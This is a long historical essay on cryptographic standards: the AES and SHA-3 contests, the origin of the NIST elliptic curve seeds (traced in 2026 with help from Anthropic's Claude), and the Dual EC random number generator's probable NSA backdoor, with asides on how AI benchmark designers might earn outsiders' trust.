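Serpent's designers believed 16 rounds would be enough but used 32. Anderson, Biham and Knudsen (2000), in *The Case for Serpent*, argued that NIST should choose it because it was the most secure finalist. Rijndael had far fewer spare rounds. At the New York conference, someone asked a member of each team which cipher he would favour besides his own. Rijmen, who co-designed Rijndael, said RC6, and the other four said Rijndael, provided that it had at least 18 rounds.

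The round counts are a rough guide at best. MARS has two kinds of rounds, and researchers had attacked 11 of its 16 main rounds with the outer rounds removed. Nechvatal and colleagues also warn that the measure penalises simple or familiar designs, because more people find ways to attack them. Many of the attacks were far from practical. Bellovin (2000), in *nothing major at AES-3*, wondered what anyone could conclude from an attack that needed 2<sup>229</sup> partial encryptions and applied only to a weakened version of a cipher.

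NIST decided against adding rounds to the ciphers. The teams had not asked for more, public commenters disagreed on how many to add and to which ciphers, and the speed tests would have had to be redone or estimated. NIST also rejected a proposal to score each cipher numerically, because people disagreed about how to weight the criteria and a formula the public had not discussed would have looked unfair. Instead, NIST's team discussed the ciphers criterion by criterion and wrote its report as it went.

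On 2 October 2000, NIST chose Rijndael and published its report. All five finalists seemed secure enough, though Nechvatal and colleagues admit that judging the security of any unbroken cipher is "largely guesswork". Rijndael stood out because it ran well on almost all hardware, from large computers to smart cards with very little memory. After another round of public comments, it became the official standard in late 2001.

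### Surprise, but not suspicion

Berson remembers the reaction to Rijndael as "Surprise, but not suspicion". Bruce Schneier, whose team had lost with Twofish, wrote that he had nothing but good things to say about NIST and the process. The choice could have raised suspicion, because NIST took advice from the NSA and had passed over the cipher with the widest security margin, picked one with a narrower margin and refused to strengthen it. Critics of DES had started from similar facts when they objected to its 56-bit key.

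Smid had heard a rumour that NIST would choose IBM's MARS because the company was American and had worked with the agency on DES. NIST instead chose Rijndael, which was easier to trust because its designers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, were Belgian and neither NIST nor the NSA had any part in the design. The NSA could have planted a weakness in it only with the designers' help or a great deal of luck.

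Rijndael also has fewer places to hide a trapdoor. It has a single S-box, and its designers published the short formula that generates it. They said that anyone who suspected a trapdoor could replace the S-box with another. Some reviewers worried that such a simple formula might one day help an attacker, but they could study the formula and publish their concerns, which Lexar could not do with the unexplained tables in DES.

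The people who wanted more rounds could see the attacks, the speed tests and NIST's reasons, and most of them still liked Rijndael. They disagreed with NIST about how much speed to give up for extra safety. Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues (2000) wrote that people who "thought security was paramount chose Serpent", in a comment quoted in *Why Rijndael ?*, a later mailing-list thread.

So far NIST's judgement has held up. The attack that Anthropic's model found in 2026 gets through no more rounds than the best attacks did in 2000. (A method from 2011 does work on all ten rounds, but it is only about four times faster than trying every key.)

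Openness could not rule out that the NSA knew of a weakness in Rijndael and kept quiet. The best evidence against this came in 2003, when the NSA allowed AES to protect Secret information with any of its key lengths and Top Secret information with the two longer ones. An agency that knew of a serious flaw would have risked its own government's secrets. It might have gambled that nobody else would find the flaw, but that would have been very risky with thousands of people studying the cipher.

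### What NIST gave up and what it gained

Smid writes that NIST and the cryptographers both had to give something up. NIST gave up control over the design and the key length, and it could no longer rely mainly on the NSA's private judgement of a cipher's strength. In return, it got the work of hundreds of specialists it could not have paid. The cryptographers gave their time, and the winners also gave up royalties, in exchange for prestige and a supply of interesting research problems.

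He thinks the process may have mattered even more than the cipher, because it replaced "mutual suspicion" with cooperation. He ran the project, so he had reason to judge it favourably, but other people's behaviour supports him. The International Organization for Standardization approved DES in 1986 and then decided that cryptographic algorithms were not a suitable subject for standards. It later reversed that decision and adopted AES among others. By 2021 NIST's testing programme had approved more than 5,770 AES products, compared with fewer than 700 DES products over thirty years.

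The financial estimates are less certain. A 2018 study sponsored by NIST found that the benefits to the 74 organisations that answered its survey were about 29 times the cost of the AES programme. Extrapolating to whole industries raised the ratio to nearly 2,000 and the benefit to $250 billion. Most of that $250 billion is attributed to organisations that did not answer the survey, and any sound replacement for DES would probably have produced some of it.

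Berson, a former president of the main international association of cryptographers, credits the contest's success to four conditions:

1. **A clear vision.** Everyone knew that NIST wanted a public cipher to protect sensitive government data for decades.
2. **Explicit requirements.** Entrants knew what the cipher had to do and how NIST would judge it.
3. **Trust.** NIST worked to build it and to keep it, and the NSA's decision not to compete helped.
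4. **An existing community.** Nearly all the designers, and the main NIST staff, already met at the same academic conferences.

He wrote the conditions down for a 2019 workshop on nuclear command and communications, where the likely use was a new hotline between governments. He doubted that they would carry over easily. Governments may see a hotline as a legitimate target for spying, so the people building it would struggle to trust one another, and their own governments might be tempted to sabotage the work. The cryptographers would probably know each other already, but they would have to work with soldiers and policy staff across "oceans of distrust and, in some cases, rivers of blood". He also thought that a hotline probably needed no new cryptography, which suggests that getting the parties to cooperate would be the hardest part.

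### SHA-3 and the change after the contest

NIST soon repeated the AES process for hash functions. In 2005 Chinese researchers published a serious attack on SHA-1, a widely used hash function that the NSA had designed. NIST worried that SHA-2, also from the NSA, might be vulnerable to similar attacks. It announced a contest for a third family, SHA-3, in November 2007 and received 64 entries. In October 2012 it chose Keccak, from a European team that included Daemen.

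The trouble started after the contest ended. Keccak keeps an internal store of 1,600 bits. It mixes a piece of the message into one part of the store, scrambles the whole store, and repeats this until it has processed the entire message. Keccak never mixes the message directly into the other part, whose size is called the capacity. A larger capacity makes the function harder to attack but leaves less room for each piece of the message, so the function needs more scrambles and runs more slowly.

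A hash function has to resist two main attacks. In a collision attack, someone looks for any two files with the same fingerprint, which takes about 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> attempts for a fingerprint of *n* bits. In a preimage attack, someone looks for a file that matches a given fingerprint, which ought to take about 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. Keccak's capacity *c* limits its strength against both attacks to about 2<sup>*c*/2</sup>, so full protection against preimage attacks requires a capacity twice the length of the fingerprint. NIST had asked for this protection in its contest rules, and Keccak's designers had set the capacity accordingly.

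In August 2013 John Kelsey, a Twofish designer who had since joined NIST, presented a plan to halve it.

| Version | Capacity | Message bits per scramble | Collision attack | Preimage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit, contest rules | 512 | 1,088 | 2<sup>128</sup> | 2<sup>256</sup> |
| 256-bit, NIST's plan | 256 | 1,344 | 2<sup>128</sup> | 2<sup>128</sup> |
| 512-bit, contest rules | 1,024 | 576 | 2<sup>256</sup> | 2<sup>512</sup> |
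| 512-bit, NIST's plan | 512 | 1,088 | 2<sup>256</sup> | 2<sup>256</sup> |

The technical case for the plan was good. The 256-bit version would read about 24% more of the message with each scramble, and the 512-bit version 89% more. Neither would lose any protection against collisions. Preimage attacks would become easier in theory, but they would still take at least 2<sup>128</sup> steps, which is far beyond any attacker's reach. Keccak's designers had made the capacity adjustable from the beginning, and they publicly supported the plan.

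Critics objected that NIST was changing the terms after it had picked the winner. The other finalists had designed their functions to meet the original preimage requirement, and reviewers had spent years judging all the entries against it. Users might also assume that a 256-bit hash function gave 256 bits of protection against preimage attacks. In September, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. After that, few people were receptive to NIST's case for a lower security level.

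NIST backed down in November 2013, and the standard it published in August 2015 kept the original capacities. The standard also included two related functions, SHAKE128 and SHAKE256, with the smaller capacities from the plan, so people who wanted the faster settings could choose them knowingly.

The reversal had drawbacks. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, whose own design lost the contest, calls the 2<sup>512</sup> target useless and complains that it made the result larger and slower than necessary (Bernstein (2024), in *Cryptographic Competitions*). He points out that slow cryptography can itself harm security if it drives people to use something weak or nothing at all. But his paper also examines how well such contests reduce security risks, and he can think of many more failures among algorithms selected without a competition.

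He is probably right about the engineering, but NIST was also right to back down. Few users could have checked its argument about preimages, while anyone could see that it had lowered a requirement after the contest. NIST could have avoided most of the trouble by debating that requirement in 2007, before anyone knew whose design would benefit.

Designers of AI safety benchmarks will also find mistakes in their scoring rules after seeing the results. How can they correct a rule without appearing to favor a particular company? And who would have as strong a motive to find flaws in a benchmark as the AES teams had to break each other's ciphers?

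## The NIST elliptic curves: 26 years of suspicion over unexplained numbers

While NIST was choosing AES in public, it was also preparing to publish a set of numbers that the NSA had supplied without explanation. The numbers define elliptic curves, which now help secure much of the web. By the time outsiders pressed for an explanation, the NSA mathematician who had produced the numbers no longer remembered how, and the answer did not come out until October 2026.

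### A curve, a constant and a seed

The curves that matter most here share one form, which Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, writes as

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*)

Here *p* is a large prime, and "mod *p*" means that two numbers count as equal if they leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A point on the curve is a pair of numbers (*x*, *y*) that fits the equation, and there is a rule for adding two points to get a third. A user picks a secret number *k*, adds together *k* copies of a fixed base point and publishes the resulting point. A computer can calculate this point quickly, but working back from it to *k* is extremely slow. On the curve P-256, where *p* has 256 bits, the best general method needs about 2<sup>128</sup> steps.

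A few curves are far weaker. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, recount that researchers found one weak class in 1990, and that another, the "anomalous" curves with exactly *p* points, became public in 1997. Both are easy to recognise and avoid. But a committee of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) was writing an elliptic curve standard at the time, and its members wondered whether more weak classes would turn up. They decided to include some curves picked at random, which would be unlikely to belong to any rare, undiscovered class.

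The number of points on a good curve must also be prime or nearly prime, and counting the points was still very difficult in 1997. The NSA's representative offered to supply suitable curves. As a safeguard, the agency would take a 160-bit seed, hash it with SHA-1 and use the output to compute the constant *b*. ANSI published the curves with their seeds in 1999, and NIST followed in 2000. The seed for P-256 is C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA did not explain or justify any of the seeds.

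### What the hash check leaves open

Anyone can hash the published seed and confirm that it leads to *b*. Nobody knows how to run SHA-1 backwards, so the NSA could not have started with a weak curve and worked back to a seed for it. Several standards called curves made this way "verifiably random". One, from the company Certicom, stated that "no trapdoors can have been placed in the parameters during their generation".

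The check does not show how many seeds the NSA tried, just as a genuine video of someone tossing ten heads in a row does not show how many attempts came before it. If the NSA knew a secret way to break one curve in a billion, it could have hashed seeds until it found such a curve, and the published seed would still have passed the check. Some searching was necessary anyway. Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, estimates that only one seed in 192 to 521, depending on the size of the curve, gives a usable curve.

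Designers usually avoid this suspicion by starting from numbers that nobody could have hand-picked for a hidden purpose. In *Seed values for NIST curves*, a mailing-list post from September 2013, Nemo pointed out that SHA-1 itself uses the square roots of small numbers. He wrote that random-looking seeds made it seem that the designer had wanted to try a few, or a great many. The question of the seeds became much more pressing that same month, when newspapers reported that the NSA had planted a backdoor in another NIST standard, Dual EC.

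In 2014, according to Cook, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein emailed Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had generated the seeds. Solinas said that he had hashed a joke in English but could not recall the exact words. In a version that Valsorda quotes, the joke was something like "Jerry deserves a raise", and the phrase was lost when his computer was replaced. Solinas, who died in early 2023, had tried every similar phrase he could think of. In *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, Weis reports asking NIST for its records in 2019 and being told that it had none.

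### Curves made to order

Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) had meanwhile shown how much a designer could get past the hash check. They wrote *How to manipulate curve standards* as mock advice to Jerry, a corrupt standards author who secretly knows how to break a small fraction of curves and can publish any curve that the public will accept. His freedom therefore depends on how much evidence the public demands, which may be very little. They note that France's cybersecurity agency published a curve in 2011 with no justification.

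For its demonstration, the group, which called itself the BADA55 Research Team, used a harmless property in place of the secret weakness. It looked for curves whose constant *b* begins with BADA55EC in hexadecimal (base-16) notation. About one in 4.3 billion random constants begins that way. The team generated about 250 such curves in roughly two days on 41 graphics cards. It published three, each with a seed that anyone could hash to confirm the constant. All three passed the standard security tests, plus an extra one that the NIST curve P-224 fails.

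They even drafted a sales pitch for a sabotaged curve, promising that it would fix the flaw in P-224, replace the NSA's hash function with the winner of the SHA-3 contest and come from more trustworthy people. All of that could be true of a curve with a secret weakness.

The experiment proves that the hash check permits this kind of cheating, but it is not evidence that the NSA cheated. The 2015 version of *How to manipulate curve standards* describes itself as an estimate of the effort sabotage would take, not a judgment about which standards anyone had sabotaged. Cheating would also have been harder for the NSA in 1997, because computers and methods for counting points were slower.

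### Brainpool's unchecked procedure

A German-led working group called Brainpool had tried to improve on the NIST curves. In its 2005 standard, the group objected that nobody had justified the NIST seeds, and it gave a systematic procedure for generating new curves. Readers could run the procedure and compare the results with the published curves.

Apparently nobody ran Brainpool's original procedure until the BADA55 Research Team (2015) did. It produced the published 512-bit curve but none of the six smaller ones. A later Brainpool document had already given a different procedure, which does produce all seven, after a reader asked for one. Neither that document nor Brainpool's website mentioned that the original procedure gave the wrong curves.

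Readers could have spotted another oddity in Brainpool's curves without running any code. Each curve has two constants, *A* and *B*, both supposedly random. In the 256-bit curve, the last 24 hexadecimal digits of *A* are the same as the first 24 digits of *B*. Two independent random numbers would match this way about once in 2<sup>96</sup> tries. Bernstein and his colleague Tanja Lange pointed out the overlap in 2013, eight years after the standard appeared. Johannes Merkle, lead author on a later Brainpool document, wrote, "I admit that this is unfortunate."

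Both problems can come from an overcomplicated way of feeding inputs to the hash function, and neither is a sign of sabotage. But an open procedure protects users only if someone runs it. Brainpool's promise that anyone could verify its curves reassured people for years, even though the verification would have failed.

### How large a secret would the NSA have needed?

Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes thought the suspicion was far-fetched. Their main argument is a calculation for P-256:

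1. There are about 2<sup>257</sup> essentially different curves for a given 256-bit prime.
2. About one in 2<sup>8</sup> has a prime number of points, which leaves 2<sup>249</sup> that look safe.
3. Suppose the NSA could break one in 2<sup>40</sup> of those. It would find a weak one after trying about 2<sup>8</sup> × 2<sup>40</sup> = 2<sup>48</sup> seeds.
4. The weak class would then contain 2<sup>249</sup> ÷ 2<sup>40</sup> = 2<sup>209</sup> curves.

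The NSA would have had to know about this enormous class in 1997, and every outside mathematician would have had to miss it since. A smaller class would be easier to miss, but the NSA would have had to try more seeds to hit it. The weak classes that mathematicians know about are far too rare to find by trying seeds. For example, the number of points on a 256-bit curve can take about 2<sup>130</sup> values, and only one of them makes the curve anomalous, so very roughly one curve in 2<sup>130</sup> is anomalous.

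Koblitz and Menezes add that the NSA approved P-256 and P-384 for classified US communications in 2005, so if it had known the curves were weak, it would have been risking its own government's secrets, as with AES.

In 2017 Bernstein and Lange described a cleverer method, which needs a class of only 2<sup>61</sup> weak curves. The NSA would only have to find a seed whose curve has the same number of points as some weak curve, rather than a seed that produces a weak curve itself. Two curves with the same number of points can be connected by a chain of maps called isogenies, which convert the problem of finding *k* on one curve into the same problem on the other. An attacker who can break the weak curve can therefore break the published one.

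The search works like the birthday paradox, in which a surprisingly small group is likely to include two people who share a birthday. There are about 2<sup>122</sup> possible prime values for the number of points. If the NSA collects 2<sup>61</sup> values from seeds and another 2<sup>61</sup> from weak curves, it has 2<sup>122</sup> pairs to compare and can expect about one match. Since only one curve in 2<sup>8</sup> has a prime number of points, the NSA must examine about 2<sup>69</sup> curves on each side, or 2<sup>70</sup> in all.

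Koblitz and Menezes conceded that they had overstated the technical difficulty. They still estimated that the work would take at least 2<sup>86</sup> elementary operations, which was almost certainly beyond the NSA in 1997, and they doubted that even this smaller class existed. They were probably right, but their case now rested partly on a guess about a secret agency's computing power. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, was not seriously worried about the curves either, but in October 2023 he announced a prize for anyone who could explain the five best-known seeds, to clear up the remaining doubts.

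### "It's just timestamps"

Earlier searchers, including some Anthropic employees, had hashed one joke about Jerry after another. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal version of its model Claude had found the answer by dropping the theory that it was a joke. The model needed less than half an hour, according to the Russian news report *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ, которую не могли разгадать* (Antipov, 2026).

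*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes the search. Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used one of the random number generators that came with 1990s programming tools, and it wrote a scanner to look for their traces. In some of the seeds, every 32-bit block began with a zero bit, which would happen by chance once in 5,810 times. A common generator called lrand48 leaves this trace because it outputs only 31 bits at a time.

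The generator stores a 48-bit number. At each step it multiplies the number by one constant, adds another and keeps the last 48 bits. This is far too predictable for making secret keys, and anyone who knows the stored number can run the steps backwards as easily as forwards. The seeds for P-256 and its related curves preserve only eight bits from each step, but 20 of these pieces are enough to work out the stored number with a standard mathematical tool. Claude then ran the steps back to the value that the program had started the generator with, which was the time on the computer's clock in seconds since 1970.

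All ten seeds of this kind, five from NIST and five found only in the ANSI standard, trace back to times between May 1997 and April 1998. The program took 20 bytes from the generator, tested them as a seed, and took the next 20 if the resulting curve was unsuitable. Valsorda (2026) wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds, as he reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The table gives his results for the five NIST curves.

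| Curve | Starting time (UTC) | Position of the published seed | Earlier usable seeds skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th | 0 |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th | 0 |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd | 1 |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th | 0 |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th | 3 |

The match cannot be a coincidence. Two years contain about 2<sup>26</sup> seconds, and 2<sup>13</sup> positions are enough to cover every row, so this method could have produced at most 2<sup>39</sup> different seeds. A random 160-bit number would have about a 1 in 2<sup>121</sup> chance of being one of them, and the method explains ten seeds.

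Solinas had apparently acted in good faith and misremembered. The $36,864 prize went to the Internet Security Research Group, a nonprofit. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, writes on the group's behalf that such doubt "chips away at trust".

### About a billion choices

The clock does not rule out cheating altogether, because the NSA could have tried one starting time after another until it got a curve it liked. But it would soon have run out of times. Valsorda generously lets the agency pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and then any of the first 16 usable curves from that starting time:

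- Two years contain 63,072,000 seconds, or about 2<sup>26</sup>.
- With 16 (2<sup>4</sup>) curves for each, the NSA had about 2<sup>30</sup> choices, or roughly a billion.

Bernstein and Lange's method needs about 2<sup>70</sup>, a trillion times as many. If the NSA set the clock to a false date, it could have used any starting value the generator accepts, but there are only 2<sup>32</sup> of them, which raises the total to 2<sup>36</sup>. A thousand variations on the program would raise it to about 2<sup>46</sup>, which is still far too small.

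The simpler cheat, in which the NSA tries seeds until it hits a weak curve, also becomes less plausible. With a billion choices, the agency could expect to succeed only if its secret attack worked on at least one in a billion of the curves that look safe. For P-256 that would be about 2<sup>219</sup> curves, a thousand times as many as in the class of weak curves that Koblitz and Menezes found too large to be credible.

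The program skipped some seeds that seem usable, including the 876th in the run that produced P-256, and the reason remains unexplained. Across all ten curves, it skipped 11 usable seeds and kept 10. Valsorda suggests that a bug may have wrongly rejected about half of the good curves, or that the program's tests may have used up some of the generator's output, but neither explanation fits well. Anyone who skipped seeds on purpose would have had very few to choose from. The published P-224 seed was only the fourth usable one in its run, which is within Valsorda's allowance of 16.

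Owen also notes that nobody has traced the seed of B-163, which belongs to a less popular family of curves, or the base points of the four larger curves in the table. The base points matter less than the seeds, because an attacker who could find *k* for one base point on these curves could find it for any other.

### Counting a designer's choices

The same counting argument applies to any standard with unexplained numbers. A designer who can choose among *N* acceptable versions can expect to find one with any property shared by at least one in *N* versions. Without having to judge the designer's honesty, outsiders can estimate *N* and ask whether a dangerous property could plausibly be that common.

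A designer who generates a curve from a famous constant still decides which constant and hash function to use, how to arrange the inputs and what to do when a curve fails. Twenty such decisions with two reasonable options each give about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) natural-looking procedures. Bernstein and colleagues found that someone working under rules like Brainpool's could search for a curve with a weakness that affects one in a million.

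By this measure, the clock left the NSA more freedom than Brainpool's rules would have given a cheat, although Valsorda dismisses it as "barely 30 bits". Whether a million or a billion choices is too many depends on how common an undiscovered weakness could be. Judging by Koblitz and Menezes's argument, outsiders would have noticed a weakness common enough to turn up in that many tries, so both numbers are probably small enough. That is still a judgement about mathematics, but far more people can make it than could have judged what Solinas had in mind in 1997.

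Bernstein and Lange wanted designers to leave themselves as little choice as possible, a property they call rigidity. SafeCurves' *Rigidity* lists it among the requirements for a safe curve. Valsorda considers it overrated because reasonable people disagree about which choice is best, and a designer can argue rationally for many of them. A designer could partly avoid this problem by publishing the whole procedure first and then taking the seed from a public event they don't control, such as a future lottery draw.

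The NSA could have avoided most of the trouble by releasing five clock readings and a short program along with the curves. It is hard to say how much harm the omission did. Cook believes that suspicion held back adoption of the curves, while Koblitz and Menezes saw no noticeable decline in the use of elliptic curves after 2013. Yet even they recommended switching away from the NIST curves, partly because so many people distrusted them. Valsorda now prefers the NIST curves to Curve25519, Bernstein's competing design, but both are due to be replaced by post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers.

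An AI benchmark's developer also makes many choices that readers never see, such as which tasks to drop and where to set the pass mark. How could outsiders find out how many versions the developer tried before publishing one?

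## Dual EC: a random number generator with a probable NSA backdoor

In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a random number generator called Dual EC (short for Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator). Like the NIST curves, Dual EC relied on unexplained numbers from the NSA. The seeds behind the curves turned out to come from an ordinary random number generator, which left the NSA little room to hide a weakness in them, but the numbers in Dual EC probably did hide a backdoor. Cryptographers had reported both of Dual EC's main flaws before NIST published the standard, yet NIST did not tell people to stop using it until September 2013.

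### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

When a phone connects to a bank's server, the two devices use secret random numbers to agree on an encryption key. An attacker who can predict those numbers can work out the key, however strong the cipher is. Schneier (2007), in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, warned that breaking the random number generator usually breaks the whole security system.

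Computers have few sources of true randomness, so they collect a little from unpredictable physical events and stretch it with a pseudorandom number generator. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. For each block of output, it computes a new state from the old one, then computes the output from the new state. Both computations are deterministic, so anyone who learns the state can compute every later output.

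Some of the outputs are public. A web server, for example, sends random numbers unencrypted at the start of a secure connection and then takes secret numbers from the same generator. It must therefore be practically impossible to work out the generator's state from an output.

### Two points and a secret number

The usual version of Dual EC works on the curve P-256 and uses two points on it, *P* and *Q*, whose coordinates NIST printed in the standard. Let *sP* mean *s* copies of *P* added together, and let x(*sP*) be the first coordinate of the resulting point. The generator produces each block of output in three steps:

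1. It replaces its state *s* with x(*sP*).
2. It uses the new state to compute *r* = x(*sQ*).
3. It drops the first 16 of the 256 bits of *r* and outputs the other 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

Working back from *sQ* to *s* would take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. But suppose someone knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. The order of multiplication does not matter, so

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

and x(*sP*) is the generator's next state.

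A designer can easily choose *P* and *Q* so as to know *d*. Suppose that on a tiny curve, seven copies of any point add up to zero. If the designer sets *Q* = 3*P*, then 5*Q* = 15*P* = *P*, so *d* is 5. On the real curve, the designer would multiply *P* by a random 256-bit number to get *Q*, and could compute *d* from that number just as easily. An outsider who sees only *P* and *Q* would need about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to find *d*.

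Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, showed how someone who knows *d* can use it:

1. The attacker sees 30 bytes of output and tries all 65,536 values of the 16 missing bits.
2. For each value, he solves the curve's equation for the second coordinate. About half the values have no solution, which leaves about 32,768 candidates for *sQ*. (Each has two possible second coordinates, but both lead to the same next state.)
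3. He multiplies each candidate by *d* and takes the first coordinate, which gives him a list of possible next states.
4. He computes the next output from each of these states and keeps the state whose output matches the next bytes he sees.
5. He runs the generator forward from that state and reads off its future outputs.

Shumow and Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, tested the attack with their own *Q*. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

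### From random numbers to secret keys

Real software often reveals fewer than 32 bytes in a row. In *Dual EC* (2015), Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen describe testing the attack with seven colleagues on TLS, the system that protects web connections. They did not know the NSA's *d*, so they replaced the points in four software libraries with points whose *d* they knew.

On a small research cluster, the attack on the C version of RSA Security's BSAFE library took less than three seconds at worst. Attacking the Java version took about an hour because it revealed only 28 consecutive bytes, which left 32 bits to guess instead of 16. Attacking Microsoft's library took up to three hours. An attacker could also record a connection and decrypt it years later.

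The fourth library was a version of OpenSSL that had passed the government's validation tests. It failed its self-test whenever anyone switched Dual EC on, so probably nobody had ever used Dual EC with it. The team had to fix the bug before they could attack the library.

### How Dual EC entered the standard

Around 1998, X9, a banking standards committee accredited by ANSI, began work on a random number standard called X9.82. Kelsey recalls in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the work made little progress at first and eventually became mainly a NIST and NSA project. Dual EC was added to the draft in 2003. That same year, the United States objected to a nearly finished random number standard at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and offered a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. In 2005, ISO published a standard that included Dual EC.

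NIST began its own version, Special Publication 800-90, in 2005, partly because outsiders could not freely read the committee's documents. The new standard offered four generators, and NIST's staff concentrated on the ones they understood best. John Kelsey, one of the standard's two named authors, wrote beside the Dual EC passage in an internal draft, "Okay, so here's the limit of my competence." He asked for help from someone with the right mathematical background, such as "one of the NSA guys".

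Dual EC was far slower than the alternatives, but its supporters presented it as a conservative choice because its security rested on a well-studied mathematical problem. That argument only worked if nobody knew how *P* and *Q* were related.

In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that it was essentially the public key for some random private key. He added that *Q* could be generated another way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Anyone who held that private key could compute *d*. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not realised at the time why this mattered.

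In January 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom filed a provisional patent application that described the backdoor, ways to use it for police access and ways to prevent it. Brown later said he had wanted the possibility to be publicly known, "at first quietly". According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson reported the problem to the banking committee in 2005. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted existing devices to qualify for validation, and that other users could reasonably generate their own points.

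NIST accepted this and added an appendix on how to generate new points. But it advised users to keep the NSA's points, and it required those points in any product submitted for government validation. A company that generated its own points for safety would therefore have made its product harder to sell to the government.

### The bias that nobody fixed

In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that Dual EC's outputs were slightly biased. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, in the Netherlands, improved his attack in May. The practical effect was small, but NIST's requirements did not allow such a bias.

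The obvious fix was to drop more bits from each output. Shumow and Ferguson later suggested dropping about half, which would leave an attacker with 2<sup>128</sup> values to guess instead of 2<sup>16</sup>. Fixing a minor statistical flaw this way would also have closed the backdoor, even if no one at NIST had considered that there might be one. The NSA told NIST that the fix was unnecessary, and NIST left the generator as it was.

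Gjøsteen's paper arrived after the comment deadline. But Bernstein and colleagues found that NIST had acted on other late comments, including one from Johnson on 31 March. NIST published the standard in June 2006 with the bias still in it.

A revision in March 2007 made the backdoor more useful. The original standard let users mix extra input, such as the time, into the state before each request. When they did, an attacker who saw only one block of output could not calculate the next state, even if he guessed the extra input correctly. The revised version updated the state once more at the end of each request, before any new input went in. The attacker could calculate that state, and then only had to guess the extra input. The official purpose was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler change would have done this better without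 repairing the backdoor, though this does not prove that anyone made the revision in order to repair it.

### A public warning and a polite refusal

Shumow and Ferguson presented the attack at a large cryptography conference in August 2007. They took care not to accuse NIST of planting a backdoor, and said they did not know whether the designer knew the secret number. In November, Schneier publicly advised people not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers and would therefore not withdraw the algorithm.

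Evidence of that kind would have been very hard to get. Outsiders could not calculate *d*, and whoever held it could use it without leaving any trace in the standard. Nobody could prove the opposite either, because the NSA had published a seed for P-256 but not for *Q*.

Some products included Dual EC even after this, though most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use it. The cr.yp.to blog's *NIST's cryptographic standardization process* (2014), a letter from Daniel Bernstein to NIST, counts 73 validation certificates for Dual EC implementations between July 2008 and March 2014. NIST put the number of validated products at more than 50. These figures overstate how widely Dual EC was used, since most of the products contained several generators. According to a NIST notice reprinted by Dark Reading, some of the products used a different generator by default.

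RSA Security's BSAFE library was the important exception, because it used Dual EC by default. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the preferred or default generator in BSAFE. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator.

### The 2013 disclosures

On 5 September 2013, *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and the news site ProPublica reported on NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked. One document described a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. The *Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness found by Shumow and Ferguson. The agency had written the standard and pushed it on the international group, an effort it privately called "a challenge in finesse".

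Within a week, NIST strongly recommended that people stop using Dual EC and reopened the standard for comment. RSA gave its customers the same advice on 19 September, according to Cryptography Engineering's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). NIST dropped Dual EC from a new draft in April 2014, and Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* dates the final revision to June 2015. The disclosures also made allied governments warier of the NSA's later ciphers.

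In December 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its NetScreen firewalls. The firewalls used Dual EC with a *Q* supplied by Juniper. Juniper had said that it passed the output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack, but outside researchers found that a bug skipped this step. In 2012 an intruder had replaced Juniper's *Q* with another. Anyone who knew the secret number behind the new *Q* could decrypt traffic that the firewalls were supposed to protect.

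The Juniper intruder only had to change one constant, not steal the NSA's *d*, because the rest of the backdoor was already in the product.

### What is documented and what is inferred

The case against the NSA is strong, but some parts of it are much better established than others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Whoever chose *P* and *Q* could have kept a working *d* | Mathematical proof, and tests by Shumow and Ferguson |
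| The NSA supplied the algorithm and the points | NIST staff confirm it |
| The NSA opposed a safer way of choosing *Q* | Johnson's email of October 2004 |
| The NSA had a programme to weaken encryption products and standards | Leaked NSA documents |
| The NSA paid RSA to make Dual EC its default | A Reuters report |
| The NSA kept *d* | Inference from its conduct and press accounts of its memos |
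| The NSA used *d* to read real messages | Suspicion, with no published proof |
| NIST knowingly helped | No good evidence |

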